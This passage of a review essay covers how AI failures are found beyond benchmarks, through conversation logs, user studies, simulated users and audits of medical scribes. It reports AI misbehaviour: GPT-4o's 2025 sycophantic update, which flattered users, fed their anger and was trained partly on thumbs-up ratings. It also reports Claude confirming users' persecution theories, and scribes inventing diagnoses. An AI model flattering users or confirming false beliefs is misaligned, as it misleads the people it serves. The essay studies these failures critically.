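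Speech recognition error rates have not improved evenly across accents. Studies cited in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) found that OpenAI's Whisper was more accurate for North American accents than for British or Australian ones, and for native speakers than for non-native speakers. In *Connecting the Dots* (2026), Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of accented English. In each collection, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points and shrank reliably over time in only two collections.

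Metzger and colleagues chose the worst-performing accent each time, so the gaps they found are larger than a typical speaker with a minority accent would experience. They also compared systems from different companies, so a setback from one release to the next doesn't mean that any one product got worse. The largest setback, 65 points, was between a version of Whisper and a Meta model built mainly to cover many more languages. Because the study concentrates on second-language and regional accents, it can't show whether the gap for African American speakers has closed since 2020.

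Such gaps may last because developers' evaluations mostly ignore accents. Their technical reports on these systems contained 61 evaluations on English test sets, and only 12 took any account of different accents. A developer could therefore release a system that was much worse for some speakers without seeing any change in its benchmark scores.

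## Conversation logs and the failures users do not notice

Public posts, interviews and diaries depend on people noticing a failure and choosing to mention it. A conversation log contains what the user typed and what the system answered even if nobody complained, so researchers can use it to look for failures the other methods miss. But a person or a model has to decide from the text alone whether the conversation went wrong.

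### What 100,000 conversations contained

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) calls a failure invisible if the user gives no overt sign of a problem. Potts and Sudhof looked for such failures in WildChat, a public dataset whose creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish the chats without identifying details. The version they used has about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They kept the English conversations, removed immediate refusals and adversarial or sexually explicit requests, and drew a random sample of 100,000. They then used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to classify each conversation in the sample.

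| Verdict | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 37,443 | |
| Invisible failure | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible failure | 7,632 | 12% |
| Both kinds (mixed) | 5,557 | 9% |

In all, 62,557 conversations contained a failure. A company that looked only for complaints and corrections would have noticed about a fifth of them.

Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into eight types, and a conversation could belong to several. Each of the three most common types outnumbered all the visible failures together:

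- In a "walkaway", the conversation stops before the user has got what they came for, and the user doesn't say why.
- In a "silent mismatch", the system gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask.
- In a "confidence trap", it states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it.

Four rarer types are drifting off the subject, repeating the same answer despite corrections, contradicting an earlier answer, and recovering only partly from an error. The eighth type covers failures with no clear explanation and includes only ten conversations.

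Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where people can run the code and see whether it works. Silent mismatches were associated with creative writing.

The method can still miss failures that depend on facts outside the chat. Unless the tenant with the broken heating had pasted in her lease, Opus could not have known that her letter needed a date.

Short conversations also raised the 79% figure considerably. In 63% of conversations, the user sent only one message, so any failure in the answer would almost certainly count as invisible. These users could have complained, but people seldom have much reason to argue with a chatbot. Among conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share was 50%.

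### The same prompts with newer models

WildChat's early conversations used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are now very old. To see whether the results still held, Potts and Sudhof gave the prompts from 2,000 single-message conversations to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models.

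Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but no user saw the new answers, so nobody could have objected to them. The test is good evidence that models improved, but it does not show whether people now notice more of the models' mistakes.

Even the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Potts and Sudhof argue that Opus 4.6 could reliably detect failures in the old conversations because it was far more capable than the models that produced them. In the new test, it judged its own answers and those of models with similar abilities. Opus will probably miss a false claim in another model's answer if it would make the same claim itself.

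### How two models came to agree

To measure reliability, Potts and Sudhof also had GPT-5.4 classify 10,000 of the conversations. When Opus and GPT-5.4 worked directly from the transcripts, their agreement was too low for the researchers' purposes, so the researchers split the work into two stages. First, Opus, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tagged each conversation with any of 63 signals that applied, such as a factual error or an expression of frustration. Opus and GPT-5.4 then classified the conversations using short reports of these tags, which also showed where the three models had disagreed.

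| What both models read | Kappa for failure status | Kappa for walkaway | Kappa for confidence trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Report and transcript | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Report only | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The researchers chose the last version because its agreement was highest. But two readers of the same summary will tend to agree even if the summary is wrong. The models agreed much less when they wrote the tags, with a kappa of 0.49 for factual errors and 0.46 for false confidence. The 0.92 therefore shows that they drew the same conclusion from the same list of tags, not that they would independently find the same false statements.

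Walkaways are the most doubtful category. From the transcripts alone, the two models agreed only 49% of the time on whether a conversation was a walkaway. Potts and Sudhof read many transcripts while developing the categories, but they do not report how often the final labels matched human judgments.

Human judges might not be able to tell from a conversation log whether the user's task was completed. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), two people judged this for a sample of conversations and agreed on 62% of them, with a kappa of 0.25. Transcripts often don't contain enough information to tell.

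### What a user's silence means

Satisfied users also leave without saying goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports that only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three chatbot datasets included a farewell. Potts and Sudhof's definition of a walkaway also requires an unmet goal, so a silent exit alone shouldn't count as one. But the model has to infer the goal. If someone asks for ten gift ideas, gets seven and leaves, they may have given up or may have found one they liked.

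A user who leaves may also have noticed the failure. Potts and Sudhof suggest that walkaways are common because failures make people abandon the conversation. If so, users noticed many failures of this most common "invisible" type, even though the company could not see them. The 79% is therefore not the share of failures that users missed.

Logs are also hard to interpret when a conversation continues. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 368,644 replies to answers that users could have checked, drawn from WildChat and another public collection. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these replies. In the rest they carried on, but the logs don't show whether they believed the answer or looked it up elsewhere.

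Nobody asked the WildChat users what they had wanted or whether they got it, and a language model's guess is a poor substitute for asking. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a study of personalised research reports, four models were no better at predicting which parts real users had liked than a rule that always guessed the more common answer. Some failures can be identified only from the user's own note, as the students' ChatGPT diaries showed.

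However, users' satisfaction doesn't show that an answer was right. In *GAUGE* (2026), a human panel rated conversations in which researchers could check whether an AI agent had succeeded. Of the conversations the panel rated satisfactory, 57.5% had failed the task, almost the same as the rate in the whole sample (57.3%). In a separate set of mathematics tutoring sessions, 38.7% of those with high human ratings were verifiably wrong. This is stronger evidence than the WildChat count that failures can look like successes, because it doesn't depend on a model's guess about what the user wanted.

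WildChat is also an unusual sample. Hicke and Tomlinson compared it with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024 and found that WildChat contained too many highly proficient users and too many templated prompts that looked automated. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that nearly 95% of WildChat's users appear only once, so researchers can seldom see whether someone came back to report that the advice had failed. The 63% failure rate is not a reliable estimate for ordinary users, and certainly not for current models.

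### Experienced users and novices

In a companion study, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) asked how failures vary with a user's skill. They sampled about 1,000 conversations a month from a larger version of WildChat, covering May 2023 to July 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the user's skill with AI, or "fluency", in each conversation as high, moderate, low or minimal. The researchers then removed 4,335 copies of a viral prompt for making images and 1,654 conversations that seemed to come from a bot in a gaming group, because both distorted the results, leaving 20,969 conversations.

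| | High fluency | Minimal fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Average task complexity (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Conversations with a failure | 64% | 24% |
| Share of failures that were visible | 59% | 12% |
| Share of failures that were invisible | 22.1% | 85.6% |
| Conversations with an invisible failure | about 14% | about 21% |

The last row is the failure rate multiplied by the invisible share. Novices had more invisible failures, but the difference is much smaller than the gap between 22.1% and 85.6%. Most of that gap comes from the many visible failures of skilled users, who attempted harder tasks and objected when something went wrong. In a statistical model that controlled for task complexity and conversation length, higher fluency was associated with more success.

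Part of the result comes from how Sonnet rated fluency. It used the same conversations that Opus checked for failures, and it counted refining an answer over several messages as a sign of skill and passive acceptance as a sign of a lack of skill. A user who corrects the system is therefore likely both to get a higher fluency rating and to make the failure visible. The ratings also describe conversations rather than people, so an expert who types one quick question could easily look like a novice.

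Hicke and Tomlinson avoided this circularity by measuring experience as the number of days on which a person used Copilot. People who used it on more days completed more tasks, though they warn that their completion measure partly reflects how concrete the request was. Frequent users also behaved differently from the start, and individuals changed little over six months.

Many studies of AI failures recruit people who use AI nearly every day, as Mittal and colleagues did for their survey of agent users. They are good informants about failures that users can notice. But Hicke and Tomlinson's results suggest that occasional users are not just frequent users at an earlier stage, so a study needs to recruit both.

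Interviews alone won't be enough for novices, who may honestly report that everything went well when it didn't. Researchers should also collect their conversations with the AI, ask what they wanted from each one, and have someone who knows the subject check the AI's answers. They should classify people by their past use of AI before reading the conversations, so that they don't treat complaints as evidence of experience.

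### Company logs and who can see them

AI companies have far larger and more recent logs than WildChat, but they can't publish them without exposing their users. Anthropic addresses this with a tool called Clio, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) explains that Claude reads each conversation and notes features such as its topic, leaving out private details. The tool groups similar conversations, and Claude writes a title and summary for each group. The tool then drops groups with too few users or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining summaries for identifying details.

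Researchers inside the company see only these summaries and counts, except for Anthropic's Trust and Safety team, which can trace a suspicious group back to individual accounts. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, design their own studies. They never saw a conversation either, and Anthropic's staff reviewed the results before releasing them. The company could not veto unflattering findings, but it chose the teams and decided what data to share.

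This protects users but makes mistakes hard to find, because nobody can open a conversation to check whether Claude described it correctly. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers require Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one even where nothing went wrong. Summaries can also make ordinary behaviour sound worse, for example by calling a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories, rather than the size of these groups, to measure how common a harm is.

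In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford group used both fixed categories and open-ended groups to analyse 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. They found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of them. The researchers also labelled Clio's open-ended descriptions of users' responses by hand, and found that users actively tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. This does not necessarily contradict the WildChat study, because friction includes useful clarification as well as failure, and the analysis did not capture users who left the chat altogether.

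Company logs can also show harms in conversations that users liked at the time. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their values with Claude's, or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. In one pattern, users described theories of persecution and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED".

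In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and later regretting it. But people who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still gave favourable ratings. A company that judged Claude by its thumbs-up rate would count these conversations as successes.

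Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential harm, since a single conversation rarely shows what the person did next. Anthropic lists user interviews and analysis across several conversations among the ways to find out. Even these methods would miss some problems, because logs contain only what people chose to bring to the system. In its economic research, Anthropic points out that users tend to bring Claude tasks they expect it to handle, so someone who has given up on using AI for a particular task leaves no failed conversation to study.

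## The same system tested by benchmark and by users

Conversation logs record what people typed, but seldom whether they got the right answer. A direct test of what benchmarks miss needs tasks with known answers, which the same model attempts once alone and once with a person asking. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) ran such a test.

### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

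Chang and colleagues took 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and asked people to answer them by chatting with a model. They recruited 650 people online for the main study and collected 7,336 conversations, including those from two pilots. Each participant answered three questions alone and nine with help from either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. Participants earned $5 plus 10 cents per correct answer. The website blocked copying, so they had to retype each question or put it into their own words.

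The researchers also gave each question to each model 50 times with no person involved. In the usual benchmark format, the model could reply only with a letter from A to D. In a second format, it could reply at length, as a chatbot does, and another model picked out the answer from its reply.

| Accuracy (%) | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free reply | User alone | User with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
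| **GPT-4o** | | | | |
| Elementary mathematics | 74 | 99 | 78 | 92 |
| High school mathematics | 49 | 85 | 41 | 70 |
| College mathematics | 44 | 73 | 28 | 52 |
| Physics | 96 | 97 | 55 | 84 |
| Moral scenarios | 80 | 72 | 73 | 79 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | |
| Elementary mathematics | 43 | 88 | 81 | 86 |
| High school mathematics | 30 | 64 | 45 | 62 |
| College mathematics | 30 | 41 | 40 | 46 |
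| Physics | 57 | 62 | 46 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 31 | 49 | 79 | 72 |

The last column covers people who could use the chatbot straight away. Others had to try each question themselves first, and their final results were within six points of those in the column.

When the model answered with only a letter, its score differed from that of people using the model by 21 points on average. When it could reply freely, the difference was 10 points. About half of the error therefore came from the usual letter-only format, which developers can change without recruiting participants. The rest came from adding a person, which didn't always lower the score. People using GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone in every subject except moral scenarios, while people using Llama roughly matched or beat Llama alone.

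GPT-4o's lead over Llama also fell, from 25 points when the models worked alone with free-form replies to 9 points when people used them. A company deciding whether the stronger model was worth its price would want the second figure.

The model's free-reply accuracy predicted joint accuracy poorly on individual questions. The correlation was about 0.45, whereas chance variation alone would have left it at 0.88 or higher. A formula that combined the model's accuracy with that of people working alone reached only 0.63.

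To find out why, Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user got the answer wrong although GPT-4o alone had been right all 50 times. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Often the user had asked a related but different question, or left out information the problem needed. For example, one question asks which of four numbers does not round to 500. Someone who asks only how rounding works could get a correct explanation and still choose the wrong number.

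Users also probably helped the models by the way they asked. On questions that a model almost never got right alone, users who reached the correct answer had got it from the model nearly half the time. Overall, the AI helped users. Those who first answered on their own corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the chatbot and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the user restates the question almost exactly, the model answers and the user submits that answer. The ban on copying the question must have lowered this figure. Chang and colleagues imposed it to simulate users who have a question in mind rather than on paper, which is reasonable for most uses but not for a student with a worksheet. The participants also hadn't chosen the questions and may have cared less about the answers than real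 users would.

### Where correct medical advice gets lost

The loss was larger in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study of medical advice. In late 2024, 1,298 people in the UK read scenarios written by doctors and imagined having the symptoms. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used their usual sources, mostly search engines and health websites.

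The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario, but in only 66% to 73% when conversing with participants. Participants named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, significantly less often than the control group.

The researchers read 30 of the transcripts. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users supplied more later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

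Part of the drop from 94.9% comes from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included one correct condition, so a model that listed several had more chances than a participant, who listed 1.33 on average. The drop was smaller for the choice of care, which allowed only one answer. The models alone scored 56.3%, while people using them scored under 44.2%, no better than the control group.

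A conventional benchmark would not have revealed this problem. Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions, while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that such tests begin after someone has done the hard part of turning a patient's worries into a well-formed question. Doctors do this by taking a history. In an older study it cites, the diagnosis made from the referral letter and history alone proved correct for 66 of 80 new patients.

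Artificial test formats can also exaggerate failures. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 cases written by clinicians and found that OpenAI's health tool, launched in January 2026, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five general models on similar cases. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% with exam-style prompts to 70.1% with messages phrased as a patient might phrase them. But researchers wrote those messages, so this test also doesn't show what real patients would have forgotten to mention.

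### Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so many developers have a second model simulate the user. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to play the user with real users' conversations about 237 of the questions, then tested it on the other 159. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and real users' accuracy.

| Method | Users with GPT-4o | Users with Llama |
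|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, free reply | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Training the simulator helped a lot, mainly because the untrained version seldom reproduced human mistakes. But for Llama, the trained simulator did only slightly better than the free-reply test (0.65 against 0.61), which needs no conversations.

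The medical study had a similar problem with untrained simulators. Simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. They were also too uniform, since ten simulated patients given the same model and scenario nearly always made the same choice between right and wrong care.

Later studies used τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. A model plays a customer who wants, for instance, to change a flight, and a program checks whether the airline's records end up correct. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer instead. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

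Simulated customers are easier to serve because they volunteer details and stay polite. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% for people. In a small trial, telling a simulator to behave more like a person made some features more lifelike but lowered its overall resemblance to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Zhou and colleagues also asked the people playing customers whether the agent had done the job. Of the attempts the program marked as failures, they judged 70.6% to be successes, and of those it marked as successes, they judged 33% to be failures or only partly successful. It isn't clear which judgments are right. The program accepts only one final state of the records, so it can reject another sensible solution, and later audits found faults in some of the tasks. But the participants weren't real customers,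 so they may have overlooked a wrong detail in a booking.

The agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the same agent succeeded in 67.0% of shopping tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. With American participants on a smaller set of tasks, its success rate was 50.6% with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a gap that testing only with a standard simulator would not reveal.

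Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulators make the hardest tasks look too hard, since people succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because they chose the tasks for those failures, and the agent might well have passed some of them on a sixth run.

The study's analysis of failed conversations is more useful. The agent was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but in only 24.5% of those with people, who more often misunderstood the task or did only part of it. The study classes these mistakes as user errors, but a shop could just as well treat them as design problems, because its real customers will misunderstand things too.

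Some behaviour hardly appears in simulations. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with the customers in 2,790 real sales conversations. After a sales pitch, the simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time and the real ones 45%. An agent trained on simulated customers would get little practice with people who decide not to buy.

Zhou and colleagues sensibly suggest comparing agents on a broad set of tasks with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the ranking of the agents changes, the simulated result can't support a claim about real users.

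### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their own interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

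Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence. The first was a set of benchmarks, which it calls offline evaluations, and the results generally looked good. But none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, so good scores were no evidence that the model was free of it.

OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compare the ratings and behaviour of users given the new version with those of other users. The small group who tried the update seemed to like it, probably because it flattered them.

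The update also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. If that is right, the A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that the model had learned to get.

The third kind of evidence was qualitative. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, and some said it felt slightly off or were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. The company launched the update because users had responded positively, and later called this "the wrong call".

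Ordinary users' ratings in a small trial favoured the update, but their feedback during a weekend of general use helped to get it withdrawn. A count of user approvals, taken alone, can mislead as badly as a benchmark.

### How often would such a hunch be wrong?

The testers were right about this update, but their misgivings may not be a reliable warning in general. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, and its account leaves out how often testers had misgivings about one that turned out fine. With enough testers, someone will dislike almost any change in a model's personality.

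Suppose testers had misgivings about eight of 20 updates, two of those eight went badly, and the other 12 were all fine. The testers would have caught every bad update, but three out of four warnings would have been false alarms. These numbers are invented, but one remembered success could come from a record like this or a much worse one.

Whether that record is good enough depends on what a warning leads to. Three false alarms are worth accepting to avoid a harmful release if each leads to a few days of targeted testing, but they are much harder to justify if every warning cancels an update. OpenAI promised to go beyond extra testing by blocking launches on qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests look good.

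Companies could measure the value of these hunches by having testers write down before each launch what they expect to go wrong and how confident they are. The predictions would need to be more specific than "slightly off," which is too vague to score afterwards. For example, a company could test "it will praise a bad business plan" the same day.

### Turning a known failure into a benchmark

A defender of benchmarks can reply that all these gaps are temporary. Once somebody has described a failure, researchers can write a test for it and run it on every new model, whereas interviews and diary studies take a lot of work to repeat.

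The history of sycophancy supports this reply in one respect. Researchers had been testing for sycophancy since 2022, and OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o before the April 2025 update. But OpenAI had not made sycophancy tests part of its launch process, which it later promised to do. The episode is good evidence that a company's chosen tests can miss a failure, but not that benchmarks cannot detect it.

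A test for one form of sycophancy may not catch another. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) explains that SycEval gives models scripted objections of four strengths, while ELEPHANT tests whether they protect a user's self-image too much. PENDULUM checks whether an objection can make a model deny what is in a picture. A model could stick to a correct arithmetic answer when a user objects and still encourage someone to quit their job in a rage. OpenAI also found that memory of earlier chats sometimes made sycophancy worse, and *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) introduces a benchmark for agents with memory.

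Other benchmarks began with users' complaints. One was Humanity's First Exam, on which the best models now get nearly everything right in a single try. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) lists 31 behaviours linked to AI companionship, drawn from psychological theory and users' posts, and uses 368 prompts to elicit them. Gemma 3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude 4 all reinforced companionship much more often than they set boundaries. Those models are now old, but anyone can run the same prompts on new ones.

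Missing details like those in the medical study can also be tested. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 simulated consultations about headaches in which researchers withheld part of the patient's history. In 5.2% of cases with the full history, models recognised that they couldn't yet decide. With only a fifth of the information, this rose to just 13.8%.

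### What the conversion loses

A benchmark like INTIMA scores the model's replies, not their effects on users. The same affectionate reply might comfort one user and keep another from calling a friend. Some harms, such as users' grief over a withdrawn model, can't be tested with a prompt.

Benchmarks also have trouble capturing how an interaction develops over time. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) points out that a test of isolated replies can't capture repeated encouragement of dependence. Newer benchmarks use whole conversations. In *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user trained on real, de-identified data reveals more about itself only if the AI companion's earlier replies have earned it. This is more realistic, but the result depends on how closely the simulated user's reactions match a real person's.

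Relying on simulated users can be a serious weakness in tests of sycophancy. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared simulated replies with what real WildChat users wrote next. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of the replies that challenged their opinion and 8.2% of those that endorsed it. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of both kinds of reply. Its pushback depended on whether the assistant was correct, and it sometimes argued against the opinion it was supposed to hold.

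A sycophancy benchmark with this simulator would put pressure on a model mainly when the model was wrong, but the more important test is whether a model gives way when it is right and the user is stubborn. As simulators, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 reacted to disagreement more like people do, but they pushed back far too often. Huang tested them on only 200 conversations and used language models to label the reactions, so the exact differences are uncertain. Benchmark developers would need to check their own simulators against real users anyway.

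Grading is another weak point. *UXBench* (2026) tested how well 26 models could predict whether users had liked or disliked real interactions. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified 89.1% of the interactions users liked but only 61.5% of those they disliked. An automatic grader with the same bias would pass many replies that users had disliked, including some of the failures that prompted researchers to build the test.

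In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Google researchers Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend building some benchmarks with members of the public and repeatedly using problems found after release to choose the next tests. They add that complaints alone are unlikely to be enough, so developers should also look for unreported failures.

Before a failure can enter this cycle, someone has to find it and understand it well enough to write a scoring rule. Complaints about cold flats would not show why the tenant's letter to her landlord failed. A housing adviser would have to work out that it named no date for the repair. A benchmark could then check every new model for the missing date in seconds, but it would not catch a letter that named a date and went to the wrong address under the lease until someone had traced that failure too.

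## AI medical scribes: clinician feedback compared with audits

An AI medical scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then checks and signs. Researchers have studied scribes through doctors' comments, scored test cases and an audit of finished notes, so their findings can be compared to see whether different methods find the same failures. These failures can be dangerous. Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, found scribes getting drugs and diagnoses wrong in NHS records, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026).

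### What doctors chose to report

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) draws on the comments that doctors in a large US hospital system typed into a scribe called Abridge. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used it in 50,123 outpatient encounters. Only 55 of them commented, on 467 encounters (0.93%), and one doctor wrote 151 comments.

The researchers sorted the comments with software that represents the meaning of each one as a list of numbers and groups comments with similar lists. They read the groups and discarded 77 comments that were mostly praise, fragments or remarks irrelevant to safety. They then ran the software again on the other 390. The second round was useful because the first had left 148 comments ungrouped, many of them about safety.

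In the second round, doctors commented most often on medication (72 comments, 18.5%), reporting misspelt drug names, wrong doses and vague instructions for tapering a drug. The next largest group (17.2%) concerned details missing from sleep medicine notes, such as a sleep centre's phone number, and these comments seem to come mainly from one specialist. Another 15.1% described discussions that the scribe had left out, such as those about the risks of surgery. About a quarter of the comments concerned wording and formatting, so "safety-related" is a loose label for the whole set.

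Dai and colleagues also tried limiting each doctor to ten comments, which cut the collection from 390 to 101. Only five doctors had exceeded the limit, so they must have written about 340 of the original comments. Medication errors still accounted for 21 of the remaining 101, so their prominence doesn't depend on the doctors who commented most. The sleep medicine group also remained, but the researchers had kept each doctor's most typical comments, which would preserve a complaint that one specialist made repeatedly.

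A separate survey drew 428 responses from 279 doctors, most of whom used other scribes. They described scribes inventing diagnoses and examination findings, but some also said that using a scribe prevented the typos they made when typing while listening. Dai and colleagues treat all this feedback as a sign that safety problems exist, but make no claim about how common they are, because doctors can correct an error without reporting it.

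### Test cases and live comments on Hyperscribe

Hyperscribe, made by Canvas Medical, turns a consultation into entries in the patient's electronic record, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports Hyperscribe's test scores and 107 comments from doctors who used it with patients between September and December 2025. Canvas funded the work and employs several of the researchers.

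*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 823 cases, 736 of them from real consultations. Two clinicians wrote separate weighted criteria for each case, and each picked the best and worst of several draft notes. The researchers accepted a clinician's criteria only if an automatic grader using them scored the best note above the worst in all three runs. Only 3,060 of 5,797 sets of criteria passed, so the grader often failed to reproduce a clinician's preference from that clinician's own criteria.

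Over seven versions, Hyperscribe's median score rose from 84% to 95%. Nearly all of the rise came in one step, when Canvas updated the underlying AI models. The pattern in the live comments was less clear.

| Subject of the comment | Comments | Outcomes that Canvas recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate entries | 42 | 2 fixes, 2 mismatched expectations, 2 requests for custom settings |
| Recording controls and workflow | 22 | 3 fixes, 2 requests for new features |
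| Too much or too little detail | 18 | 5 mismatched expectations, 2 requests for custom settings |
| Information attributed to the wrong person | 8 | 1 fix |
| Praise | 26 | None |

Some comments appear in more than one row. Canvas recorded six fixes and seven mismatched expectations in total. These counts can't be converted to shares of all complaints because the table has only 19 outcomes for 107 comments.

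The clearest discovery from live use was that doctors who had paused a recording couldn't stop it without first resuming it. Canvas redesigned the buttons. No score could have revealed the problem, because the test cases begin with a finished transcript.

The comments also showed that doctors wanted different amounts of detail. Some complained that the notes were almost a transcript, others that they were too short. The test allowed for some disagreement by using two clinicians per case, but a high score didn't mean that a particular doctor would want the note. Canvas classed five of these complaints as mismatched expectations, meaning that the product had worked as designed, even though the doctor still had to rewrite the note.

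Other complaints overlapped with what the test could detect. One doctor received a one-sentence treatment plan, and the clinicians who wrote the test criteria said treatment plans were especially hard to turn into criteria. Another doctor found that the scribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's. The criteria writers had noticed a similar error, in which the scribe recorded a doctor's personal anecdotes as the patient's history.

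Error reports fell from 78.6% of comments in September to 30.0% in December. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that their fixes worked, which is plausible for particular faults. But these percentages are shares of comments, without a count of consultations, and they would also fall if frustrated doctors stopped reporting errors.

### An audit of three commercial scribes

An audit doesn't depend on doctors' willingness to comment. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had three commercial scribes write up the same 142 consultations. One scribe used two note templates, which brought the total to 565 notes. The researchers work for a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, but they didn't test any of its products.

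They used AI models to find and check the errors:

1. Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times. Eleven passes each looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth looked for anything else. This produced 13,678 possible errors.
2. The same model rated 5,898 of these important enough to check.
3. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 separately compared each one with the full note and transcript, under instructions to reject it if they could defensibly do so. A third model settled disagreements.

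This left 618 findings in 177 notes (31.3% of the total). Different passes often found the same error, and Fox and colleagues estimate that the findings represent about 265 distinct errors. Duplicates don't affect the 31.3%, because each note counts once however many findings it has.

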